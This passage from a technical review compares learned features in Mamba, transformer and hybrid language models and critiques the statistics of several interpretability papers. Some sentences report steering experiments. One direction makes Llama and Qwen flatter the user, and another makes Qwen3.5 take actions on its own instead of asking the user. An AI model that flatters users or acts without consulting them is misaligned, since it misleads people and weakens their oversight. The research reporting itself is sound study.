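Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found the delay independently in small models they trained to recall pairs. A model reads a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then C, and must answer 3. Transformers stored the link between C and 3 at the position of the 3. In nine of the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance, the convolution moved the information one token further, to the next letter in the list.

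The delay seems to depend on how Mamba combines its convolution with its state, and recurrence alone doesn't explain it. Mamba failed the task when its convolution covered only one token. On another task, where linked items didn't have to be neighbours, Mamba could learn without the convolution, and it then stored the link in the same place as a transformer. Based, a model with short convolutions and linear attention in separate layers, also stored it there.

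The delay doesn't affect the matching of residual-stream atoms, because it occurs inside the layer. It would matter for a dictionary of the recurrent state, the memory that researchers edit in the next section's experiments. An atom for a stored pair might be active one token later in Mamba than its counterpart in a transformer. The correlation between them could then be close to zero even if both atoms carried the same information, unless the researcher shifted one list of activations by a token.

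### The claim of 99.98% alignment

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported far stronger agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026). They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's atoms align with a Pythia atom.

They counted an atom as active whenever its value was above zero, then measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both atoms are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

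J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two atoms with identical patterns of activity have an overlap of 1. The best overlaps for the 12,288 Mamba atoms ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, so no Mamba atom had a close match. If two atoms are equally common, an overlap of 0.412 means that each is active on only 58% of the other's tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues counted atoms with an overlap above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing this range.

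The missing information is how often the atoms are active. If two atoms are active independently on shares p and q of the tokens, their expected overlap is

J = pq / (p + q − pq).

For two atoms that are each active on half the tokens, this is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third.

| Share of tokens on which an atom is active | Overlap with an independent atom of the same frequency | Overlap with an atom that is always active |
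|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 58% | 0.41 | 0.58 |

An overlap of 0.35 would be impressive for atoms that are active on 1% of tokens but unremarkable for atoms that are active on half of them. Nagaraj and colleagues give no firing rates or null baseline, and acknowledge that they would need random pairs to set a principled threshold.

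The narrow range suggests that many atoms are active very often. A sparse dictionary normally has some atoms for common tokens, and these should match almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues. Here the best match was only 0.412. If every Mamba atom were active on 35% to 41% of tokens, a single Pythia atom that was always active would produce nearly all the reported overlaps. Such a Mamba dictionary would be far from sparse, but this is possible, since the ReLU dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on image models had about half their atoms active on each patch.

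A simple check would be to shift one model's record of activity by several thousand tokens and repeat the matching. This keeps each atom's frequency but destroys any real correspondence between the models. If the best overlaps stayed near 0.35, the 99.98% figure would not be evidence of a real correspondence.

The same problem affects the three atoms that Nagaraj and colleagues classify as diverging. One responds to the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles and has an overlap of 0.34. If it is active only there, as they say, the overlap expected by chance would be close to zero, so this atom may have a better match than thousands of "aligned" ones.

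Another of the three responds to web addresses, timestamps and fragments of foreign words, while its Pythia partner responds only to timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated features together. They acknowledge that a smaller dictionary alone can also merge features, and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 atoms, almost three times as many as Mamba's.

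*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how much SAE settings can change a comparison between Mamba and a transformer. It first reported 283 selective atoms in Mamba and 170 in the transformer, but withdrew these counts because the two SAEs had different dimensions. With equal dimensions, the counts were 115 and 20.

### Why raw similarity scores mislead

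Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two networks without a dictionary. Both measure whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other, so the networks' coordinates don't need to correspond. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that these scores depend on how a network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

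Suppose both networks have the same features z but store them with different matrices, as A_a z and A_b z. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, both scores approach

tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²)), where G = AᵀA.

G contains the dot products between all the feature directions. The features themselves don't appear in the formula.

For example, two networks might each store four features in two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions. One network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both can read any single active feature perfectly with a ReLU, yet the score is 4/8, or 0.5. With random directions, the score is roughly m/(m + n) for n features in m dimensions, so two networks that each store the same 7,680 features in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.09.

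In simulations by Liu and colleagues, comparing raw activations could give a higher similarity score to two networks that shared only some of their features than to two with identical features, if the second pair compressed its features more heavily. Comparing the features that SAEs recovered removed most of this distortion.

These results assume that the two networks arrange their features independently. Networks trained on the same data may not, because the arrangement can depend on the data's statistics. For example, the toy models of Elhage and colleagues gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. If the same statistics shape both networks, their arrangements could be similar, and the raw score would fall less.

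Liu and colleagues also tested the image models DINO and CLIP. In most layers, one model's SAE codes predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition, but the comparison favours the codes because the SAEs were trained jointly to reconstruct both models' activations, and each code had twice as many entries as the activation.

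Raw scores can also be too high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between unrelated networks rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test inputs. Taking the best score over many pairs of layers raises it further. They corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which inputs belong together, rerunning the full search over layer pairs after each shuffle, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

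The hypothesis in their title, proposed by Huh and colleagues, is that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even across images and text. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. A measure of whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models still correlated with ability at about 0.85 after the correction. More capable language models therefore match image models more closely in which inputs are near one another, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

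### One code for several image models

Matching separately trained SAEs adds the randomness of two training runs. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by training one dictionary for three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and its own atoms, but all three share a list of 6,144 code entries. At each training step, one model's activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ produce a code, which must then reconstruct the activations of all three:

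Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)), with L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖.

A code computed from one model explained some of the variance in the other two. Many entries had recognisable meanings, such as the colour yellow, curves or dogs' faces. Thasarathan and colleagues measured how widely the models share an entry by comparing how often it was active in each. More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three.

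An entry could be active on 5% of patches in every model but on different patches in each, so equal frequency doesn't mean equal function. A stricter measure is the share of an entry's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both others. Among the 1,000 entries that contributed most to reconstruction, this share averaged 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. If the entries are rare, these figures are far above chance, since the share would be only 0.25% for independent entries active on 5% of patches. But most activations still had no counterpart in at least one other model.

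The training objective also favours shared features, because an atom that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately, only 23% to 38% of atoms had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with none of the random atoms. Some of the remaining atoms may be real features that separate SAEs miss, while others may be compromises between the models.

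In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) studied this bias using 2,048 artificial concepts, most shared by two systems and a few exclusive to each. Jointly trained dictionaries, known as crosscoders, learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving some atoms for each system recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false ones. Crosscoders can therefore find shared features, but the number they find is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

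*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) has the same problem. Its joint dictionary explained about 87% of the variance in a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, and had fewer atoms specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. The bias towards shared atoms lowers both counts of model-specific atoms, so the difference between the counts is more informative than their size.

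The universal dictionary also provides little evidence about architecture, because DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT are all image transformers that differ mainly in training. DINOv2, which learned to match different views of the same image, had entries of its own for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. SigLIP, which learned from captions, had entries that responded both to an object and to its written name. Adding a convolutional network such as ConvNeXt would test architecture.

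### Reading images with text atoms

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on text to interpret images. Their system passes image patches through a fixed vision model, then through a trainable linear map into a fixed language model. They trained the map both to help the language model answer questions about images and to produce vectors that the SAEs could reconstruct.

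To test the result, they took the three most active text atoms for each image and layer and had a language model judge whether the description of at least one matched something in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the extra training objective roughly tripled the match rate.

The objective rewards vectors that resemble text activations, so the researchers partly built in this agreement. The systems trained without it are better evidence of whether the agreement arises naturally. In Gemma models, image vectors came to resemble text activations only in the last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they never did, although the system could still answer questions about images. So a language model can use visual information that its text dictionary describes poorly.

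Kravets and colleagues also subtracted text atoms from the patches that showed an object, or added atoms for a different one. They scored the model's new description of the image from 0 to 2, giving a 2 when only the intended object changed. The table gives average scores for 100 images.

| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Text atoms, map trained with the SAE objective | 1.43 | 1.46 |
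| Text atoms, map trained without it | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best method using SAEs trained on images | 1.06 | 0.99 |

Both of the first two rows use DINOv2, so the large difference between them shows that the training made text atoms effective on image patches. The gains of 35% and 47% over image SAEs are harder to interpret because those methods edited a different vision model, CLIP, before its output reached the language model.

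With Gemma-2-2B, the patch that most strongly activated an object's text atom lay on the object 93% of the time for DINOv2, but only 20% for CLIP. Both vision models are transformers, so the difference probably comes from their training. CLIP learned to match whole images with captions, a task that depends less on keeping information about an object at the object's position.

### Shared data or shared structure

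Features in Pythia and Mamba could match because there is a general way of representing language, or simply because both models learned from the same text. Wang and colleagues kept the training text, the tokens and the SAE method the same, so their experiment can show that the architecture matters little under those conditions, but not that features would also match between models trained on different text.

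Jiralerspong and Bricken found differences between two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies and were trained on different data. One of the atoms reserved for Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese government's positions, and strengthening or reversing it changed the model's answers on sensitive topics. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. These differences are much easier to attribute to training than to architecture. But Jiralerspong and Bricken were looking for differences and chose the number of reserved atoms themselves, so their results don't measure how similar the two models are overall.

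They also tested whether matching atoms have matching effects, which a correlation between activations can't show. They took a direction that made Llama flatter the user, found the shared atoms closest to it and combined the corresponding Qwen atoms. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it flatter the user in a similar way. The original direction's highest cosine with any atom in the dictionary was 0.38, so it was not itself one of the atoms. A similar transfer between Pythia and Mamba would be stronger evidence of shared features than another correlation.

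In the wider debate about convergence, the evidence is also weaker than the claim. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of one of the strongest forms of agreement, but the main evidence for it is shared neighbours, one of the weakest forms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need task-based tests.

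Models trained on the same data don't always learn the same features either. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text, but a number's last digit couldn't be read linearly from the LSTM until they added residual connections. Pythia, Mamba and RWKV all have a residual stream, which may be one reason their features match so well.

To separate these explanations, one could train a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two very different datasets, such as code and novels. If the data matter most, the two models trained on code should match each other better than either matches the model of its own architecture trained on novels. If all four models still shared features after single-token atoms were excluded, that would be much better evidence for a general structure.

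## Interventions on the memory of recurrent and hybrid language models

The closely matching atoms in Pythia and Mamba come from the residual stream, which both models have. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent model also has a recurrent state, which can hold a property for thousands of tokens before the model retrieves it at a later token. Residual-stream dictionaries, such as those for Mamba and Evo 2, can therefore fit well without describing this memory.

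The memory is also much larger than the residual stream. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models of *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), each recurrent layer has 16 matrices of 128 by 128, or 262,144 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the residual stream.

*Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) reports experiments on small models that had to store associations in matrices and recall them later. Erasing the first block's matrix just before the question lowered accuracy to 3.4% or less in all three training runs, where guessing gives 3.1%. Erasing the second block's matrix left accuracy above 99%, so the answer depended on the first block's matrix in particular. Yet linear probes on that raw matrix failed to recover the stored values with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A probe on the vector just before the output reached that similarity for about two thirds of examples in a separate checkpoint. The paper notes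 that other linear readouts of the matrix might still work, so the failure does not show that the storage is nonlinear.

### How each token changes the matrix

For each token, the simplest linear attention adds a product vkᵀ to its state, where v is the content and k is its address, and it never removes anything. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, old associations stay active and interfere with new ones. If the addresses are random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, the dot product of two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.09. After 1,000 tokens, a query for one item then also returns unwanted content whose total norm is about 2.8 times that of the item. Retrieval gets worse gradually as the memory fills, according to *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), whereas a memory that evicts entries loses them completely.

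Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 language models, forgets and corrects as well as adding:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ, read as oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

The forget gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole matrix. The bracket erases what the matrix holds at the new token's address k and does not change what it holds at perpendicular addresses. The last term writes the new content v at address k. The write gate β, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the update erases and writes.

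For example, suppose the content is a single number, the memory returns 4 at some address, and the model needs to store 10 there for a new token. Plain addition would give 14. With α = 1 and β = 1, Gated DeltaNet replaces the 4 with 10, and with β = 0.5 it moves halfway, to 7. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) describes this as writing the difference between the target and the memory's existing prediction. When α is below 1, content also fades with age, somewhat as in the onion codes of small GRUs. An atom's strength in such a memory therefore partly reflects how long ago the model wrote it.

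Mamba-2 has the forgetting but not the targeted erasing. In the same notation, its update is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

with the strength of the write folded into v. A quantity called Δ, which the layer computes from the input, controls how fast old content fades and how strongly new content enters.

RWKV-7 can erase at one address and write at another, while Gated DeltaNet does both at the same address. Apart from the overall fading, each token therefore changes Gated DeltaNet's memory matrix by a rank-1 matrix, which is the outer product of two vectors. In RWKV-7 the change can be rank-2, the sum of two such products.

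### Atoms shaped like a write

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds a dictionary for these matrices. It restricts every atom to a product vᵢwᵢᵀ, the same form as one Gated DeltaNet write, so an atom can replace a single write. For a 128 by 128 state, each atom needs only 256 numbers. A standard SAE could treat the same state as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each of its atoms would be an arbitrary matrix that might blend many writes.

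Young mainly studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model, running 5,000 web passages through it and training a separate TopK SAE for each head. Each SAE had 2,048 atoms, 32 of them active at a time. In the most closely studied head, in layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation data. The dictionary is smaller than the 16,384-dimensional space it describes, so it can't show whether the memory stores more features than it has dimensions.

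To test the atoms, Young replaced the model's own write at positions where the SAE was active with the strongest atom there, inserted at its own strength, and let the model continue. For comparison, Young deleted the write without replacing it, or replaced it with a random rank-1 matrix of the same strength. The score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited and original next-token probabilities, which is zero when an edit leaves those probabilities unchanged.

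| Model and layer | Positions | Median KL, atom | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Over all 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom beat deletion 92.4% of the time. The result does not depend on the choice of head, since the 15 usable heads in layer 9 averaged 89.3% and ranged from 83% to 93%.

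### Whether beating deletion is demanding

A win means only that the atom did less damage than deletion, and the remaining damage was often large. The atom lowered the median divergence by 63% in layer 9, but by less than 30% in layers 1 and 17. If the atom were a good substitute for the write, inserting it would rarely change the model's most likely next token. In layer 9, it still did so about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 65–70% for deletion.

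Deletion is also a harsh intervention, because it removes the content that the token adds but still lets the update erase the old content at that address. Skipping the whole update would be a gentler comparison, since the old content would stay in place.

Young describes an atom that barely resembles the writes it replaces (a cosine of 0.01) but beat deletion about 94% of the time. The atom is usually so weak that inserting it is almost the same as deleting the write. When Young scaled it up to the size of the model's own write, the resulting divergence rose to about 13 times that of deletion.

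Atoms that resembled the write generally did little better than those that didn't. Young sorted the active atoms into "registers", which resemble the model's writes, and "bundles", which don't. Registers beat deletion 91.4% of the time and bundles did so 89.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Atoms with a negative cosine, which point slightly away from the write, beat deletion 91.5% of the time. These results make it hard to argue that an atom succeeds because it represents what the token wrote.

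This may be because the SAE is trained to rebuild the accumulated state, which contains everything the layer has written and not yet forgotten. An atom can be strong because of something that entered the memory many tokens earlier, and the test would then write that content a second time. This repeated write may do less damage than deletion simply because the content is typical of what the memory contains.

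A simpler method supports this reading. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state, then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split its reconstruction into rank-1 parts ordered by size. The largest part, scaled to the size of the original write, beat deletion at 91.4% of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.2% for the specially shaped atoms. Young attributes the tie to the forget gate, which leaves a single rank-1 part dominating the state. The special shape did help in an earlier test on Mamba-2, where it beat deletion 82.9% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary SAE with SVD.

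The random matrix is a weak control, just as random directions are in the residual stream, and it usually did more damage than deletion. Stricter controls would substitute another active atom, the average write, or a real write from elsewhere in the passage. If those also beat deletion nine times out of ten, the swap test would provide little evidence about individual atoms.

Two of Young's measurements are also difficult to reconcile. Deleting the writes at every position where a register was active, over 20 passages, raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token. But one register alone is active on 5% of tokens. If each deletion at those tokens caused the median divergence from the table, the loss should rise by roughly 0.08 bits per token.

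### Predicting what an edit will do

Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the memory changes the score (logit) of a possible next token. Suppose we add εvwᵀ to the state and compare the edited run with the original. Later writes are the same in both runs and cancel, so the difference between the two states only fades and gets erased. If w is nearly perpendicular to the addresses of later tokens, erasing hardly affects it, and only the forget gates matter. Reading the state then gives

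Δ score ≈ ε × G × (w · q) × (v · u).

G is the product of the forget gates since the edit, so it measures the fraction of the edit that remains. The factor w · q measures how well the current query matches the edit's address, and v · u measures how well the edit's content, as it reaches the residual stream, matches the output vector u of the token in question. After 50 tokens, 36% of an edit remains if the forget gate is 0.98 at every step, but only 0.5% remains if it is 0.9. With the 0.98 gate, an edit of size 1 with an address match of 0.5 and a content match of 2 would then raise the token's score by 0.36.

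For the most likely tokens, the median R² between predicted and measured changes was 0.98 across 50 atoms at four edit sizes, but it fell to about 0.05 for the 50th most likely token. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix estimates G by least squares for each combination of prompt, atom and token. Because a fitted G can absorb whatever the later layers do to the edit, the high R² may largely show that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit.

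A separate test on 2,000 combinations of edit, token and context better shows how well the formula predicts new cases. The formula got the direction of the change right 84.6% of the time, but predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16. The pooled R² was −0.06, meaning the predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average.

Young then used the formula to choose what to write. For each target token, the content pointed towards that token's output vector. When Young wrote this content at three consecutive positions and three times the normal size, target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Tokens ranked 17,000th or lower never appeared. The trials used only 30 prompts and eight target tokens, so they are far from independent. They show that edits to the memory can control the output,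 but the content came from the output vectors, not from a learned atom.

Evidence that the atoms themselves can control the output is weaker. Removing one atom's write lowered the probability of its "preferred" token by about 11%. Young chose that token because its probability fell most when the write was deleted, and it ranked around 68,000th before the deletion. Adding the same atom at other positions had no significant effect. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, strengthening atoms that respond to sentence boundaries cut line breaks by a third, while strengthening random atoms did not. Strengthening atoms for proper nouns at another head changed nothing.

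### Where the method fails

The swap test worked in only some of the models with a matrix memory. The table compares the single heads that Young tested. Its middle column gives the median cosine between each register atom and the nearest of the model's own writes.

| Model | Similarity of register atoms to writes | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.26 | 91.2% |
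| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.15 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B (no forget gate) | 1.00 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.18 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.06 | 88.1% |

Deletion and the atom worked about equally well in the 4B model and in DeltaNet, but the atom did slightly worse in RWKV-7. This result contradicts Young's conclusion that atoms still beat deletion in RWKV-7. The ordinary SAE with SVD did no better in that model, at 47.8%.

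The 4B model has the same architecture as the 0.8B model, so architecture alone can't explain the failure. Its SAE even had a lower reconstruction error. Young suggests that reconstructing the state and matching individual writes become separate goals in larger models, and proposes training directly on the writes. In DeltaNet, a few atoms matched the writes almost perfectly yet were no better than deletion. Young attributes this to the lack of a forget gate, which lets the accumulated history outweigh any single write.

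Across these five models, atoms that resemble the writes more closely are not better replacements. Young nevertheless argues that the write rule governs how well a dictionary can work, and contrasts Gated DeltaNet's rank-1 writes with "diagonal" updates in Mamba-2 and gated linear attention. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* describes gated linear attention as using the diagonal matrix in the forget gate and still writing new content as a rank-1 product. Mamba-2's usual formulation does the same. The contrast therefore has more to do with forgetting and erasing than with the shape of the write.

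The formula also failed outside the small Qwen model, with an R² of −0.07 in Mamba-2 and −0.05 in the 4B model. Using it to steer Mamba-2's text had practically no effect across 3,600 attempts. Atoms made of two rank-1 products brought almost no improvement in Gated DeltaNet.

When Young retrained the SAE from other random seeds, fewer than 1% of atoms reappeared with a cosine above 0.9. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% to 42% of residual-stream atoms recurred, but they required a cosine of only 0.7. Young's atoms are rank-1 matrices, and the cosine between two of them is the cosine between their addresses times the cosine between their contents, so a value of 0.9 requires about 0.95 for each. Even with this stricter test, a rate below 1% gives little reason to treat single atoms as features of the memory. The numbers of registers and bundles were more stable, varying by 4% to 12% between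 seeds.

### Amplifying most of a Mamba layer

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) intervened without matrix-shaped atoms by multiplying activations inside Mamba's recurrent block by a constant. They chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M because a decomposition of the model's parameters showed an unusual peak there. They then looked for "subspaces" whose activity varied strongly with Δ, and removed each one to measure how much next-token accuracy fell.

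Of the layer's 768 subspaces, 668 passed the test for variation with Δ, and the final intervention amplified 590 (77%), 435 of them fivefold and 155 twofold. Sunku Mohan and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a bottleneck that routes information through a few subspaces. Performance improved by 8.27% on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. The paper reports a 17.5% gain for Mamba on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its comparison of layers lists the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering. The chosen subspaces did better than random ones in that comparison only because steering random ones lowered accuracy to 67%.

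They also compared Mamba's sensitivity to disturbances with GPT-2's. Small changes to hidden activations affected Mamba's output about 4.3 times as much as GPT-2's on average, with gradients of 75.7 and 17.6. The estimated Lipschitz constant, which measures worst-case amplification, was 3,523 for Mamba and 251 for GPT-2. The ratio is 14, not the 25.71 given in the paper, and Mamba's standard deviation was about twice its mean. Mamba also had smaller activations, so a change of a given size was a larger relative disturbance. Scaling the disturbances to each model's typical activation would make the comparison fairer.

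Removing subspaces linked to factual knowledge gave a clearer contrast between Mamba and GPT-2. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 46% to 475% in Mamba for all nine kinds of fact, but fell in GPT-2 for seven of the nine. This difference suggests that Mamba's recurrent block is easier to disrupt, but does not suggest that it stores facts in a few places. Even in Mamba's last layer, the subspaces linked to two prompts about the same capital typically shared 483 dimensions, compared with 76 in GPT-2.

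The SAE in this study can't test superposition, because it compresses 768 dimensions into 230. Sunku Mohan and colleagues used it to summarise the activations rather than to find a large set of features.

### What hybrids leave to attention

Young's main model has 18 recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each kind of layer in turn to test how much the model relies on it. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the DeltaNet layers and to 625 without the attention layers. However, the first test removed three times as many layers, and both tests also removed those layers' feed-forward units, so the results don't isolate the effect of the recurrent memory. Removing 18 layers at random raised perplexity even more, to an average of 1.7 million.

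Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a cleaner comparison because each of its blocks runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side, so Borobia and colleagues could switch off one path and keep everything else. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell to about chance in both cases. The recurrent path matters more for ordinary text prediction in this model, but some tasks need both.

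Exact lookup in hybrid models seems to depend on attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that switching off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval accuracy to zero. A hybrid's recurrent memory may therefore hold different features from the memory of a purely recurrent model, which has no other place to store the details needed for lookup.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found a similar division in how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They used function vectors, which are a head's average outputs over prompts that demonstrate the same task. To find the heads that matter, they inserted these averages while the model processed prompts with shuffled examples, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They then added the vectors while the model processed prompts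 with no examples. If the model then performs the task, the head's output encodes the task along one direction in a form the model can use.

Zamba2-1.2B has 37 Mamba-2 layers with six attention layers among them, while Hymba-1.5B runs Mamba and attention in parallel in all 32 layers. In both hybrids, the most influential heads were mainly attention heads. For tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, adding function vectors to the attention heads improved performance significantly, while adding them to the Mamba heads helped only a little. For tasks that require understanding a passage, such as judging its sentiment, adding them to the Mamba heads made both hybrids perform worse.

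Steering Hymba's attention alone didn't match steering both paths, so its Mamba path still contributed. Among purely recurrent models, function vectors worked in the original Mamba but had little effect in Mamba-2, even though removing heads hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that each of Mamba-2's many small heads is too narrow to hold a description of a task. The test also covers only each head's output at the last token of the prompt, so the state could contain a task description in a form that no single head reads out at that point.

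### Dictionaries within one hybrid

The most direct test of architecture's effect would compare dictionaries for attention and recurrent layers inside the same model, because those layers share training data. No published study appears to have done this with measures of dictionary quality. The closest is *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), which uses nine SAEs trained on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Eight of them form pairs at four depths, and each pair has one SAE after a Gated DeltaNet layer and one after the attention layer that follows it.

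Yap used these SAEs to steer the model's behaviour but doesn't report reconstruction or interpretability by layer type. Such scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because the residual stream after an attention layer still contains what the preceding DeltaNet layers added, so each pair of SAEs decomposes two very similar vectors. A better comparison would decompose only what each layer adds to the stream.

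One of Yap's results concerns memory. Adding a direction built from the SAE after layer 22 made the model act on its own more often instead of asking the user for help. The table shows the effect of adding this direction at different stages, averaged over 50 scenarios.

| When Yap added the direction | Actions taken without asking, per scenario |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.30 |
| Only while the model wrote its response | 0.32 |
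| Only while it read the prompt | 1.16 |
| Throughout | 2.10 |

Yap concludes that the model's behavior is determined while it processes the prompt, and that its recurrent state carries this information forward. But five attention layers come after layer 22, and a change made during the prompt also alters the keys and values they cache. Replacing only the recurrent state, or only the cached keys and values, with those from an unsteered run would show which of them carries the information.

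Young also trained an SAE on an attention layer's output in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which comes closer to a comparison by layer type. The attention SAE and the recurrent memory SAE had the same number of atoms, but 1,875 became active in the first and 316 in the second. However, the gap can't be attributed to layer type, because the attention SAE reconstructs vectors, the memory SAE reconstructs matrices, and the two layers are at different depths.

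*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, now makes a better comparison fairly easy. It includes SAEs for every layer of four Qwen3.5 models, with the same number of active atoms at every depth. All of these SAEs decompose the residual stream, so researchers could use them to test whether the stream's features change after recurrent and attention layers. They would still need to train a separate dictionary for the recurrent state.
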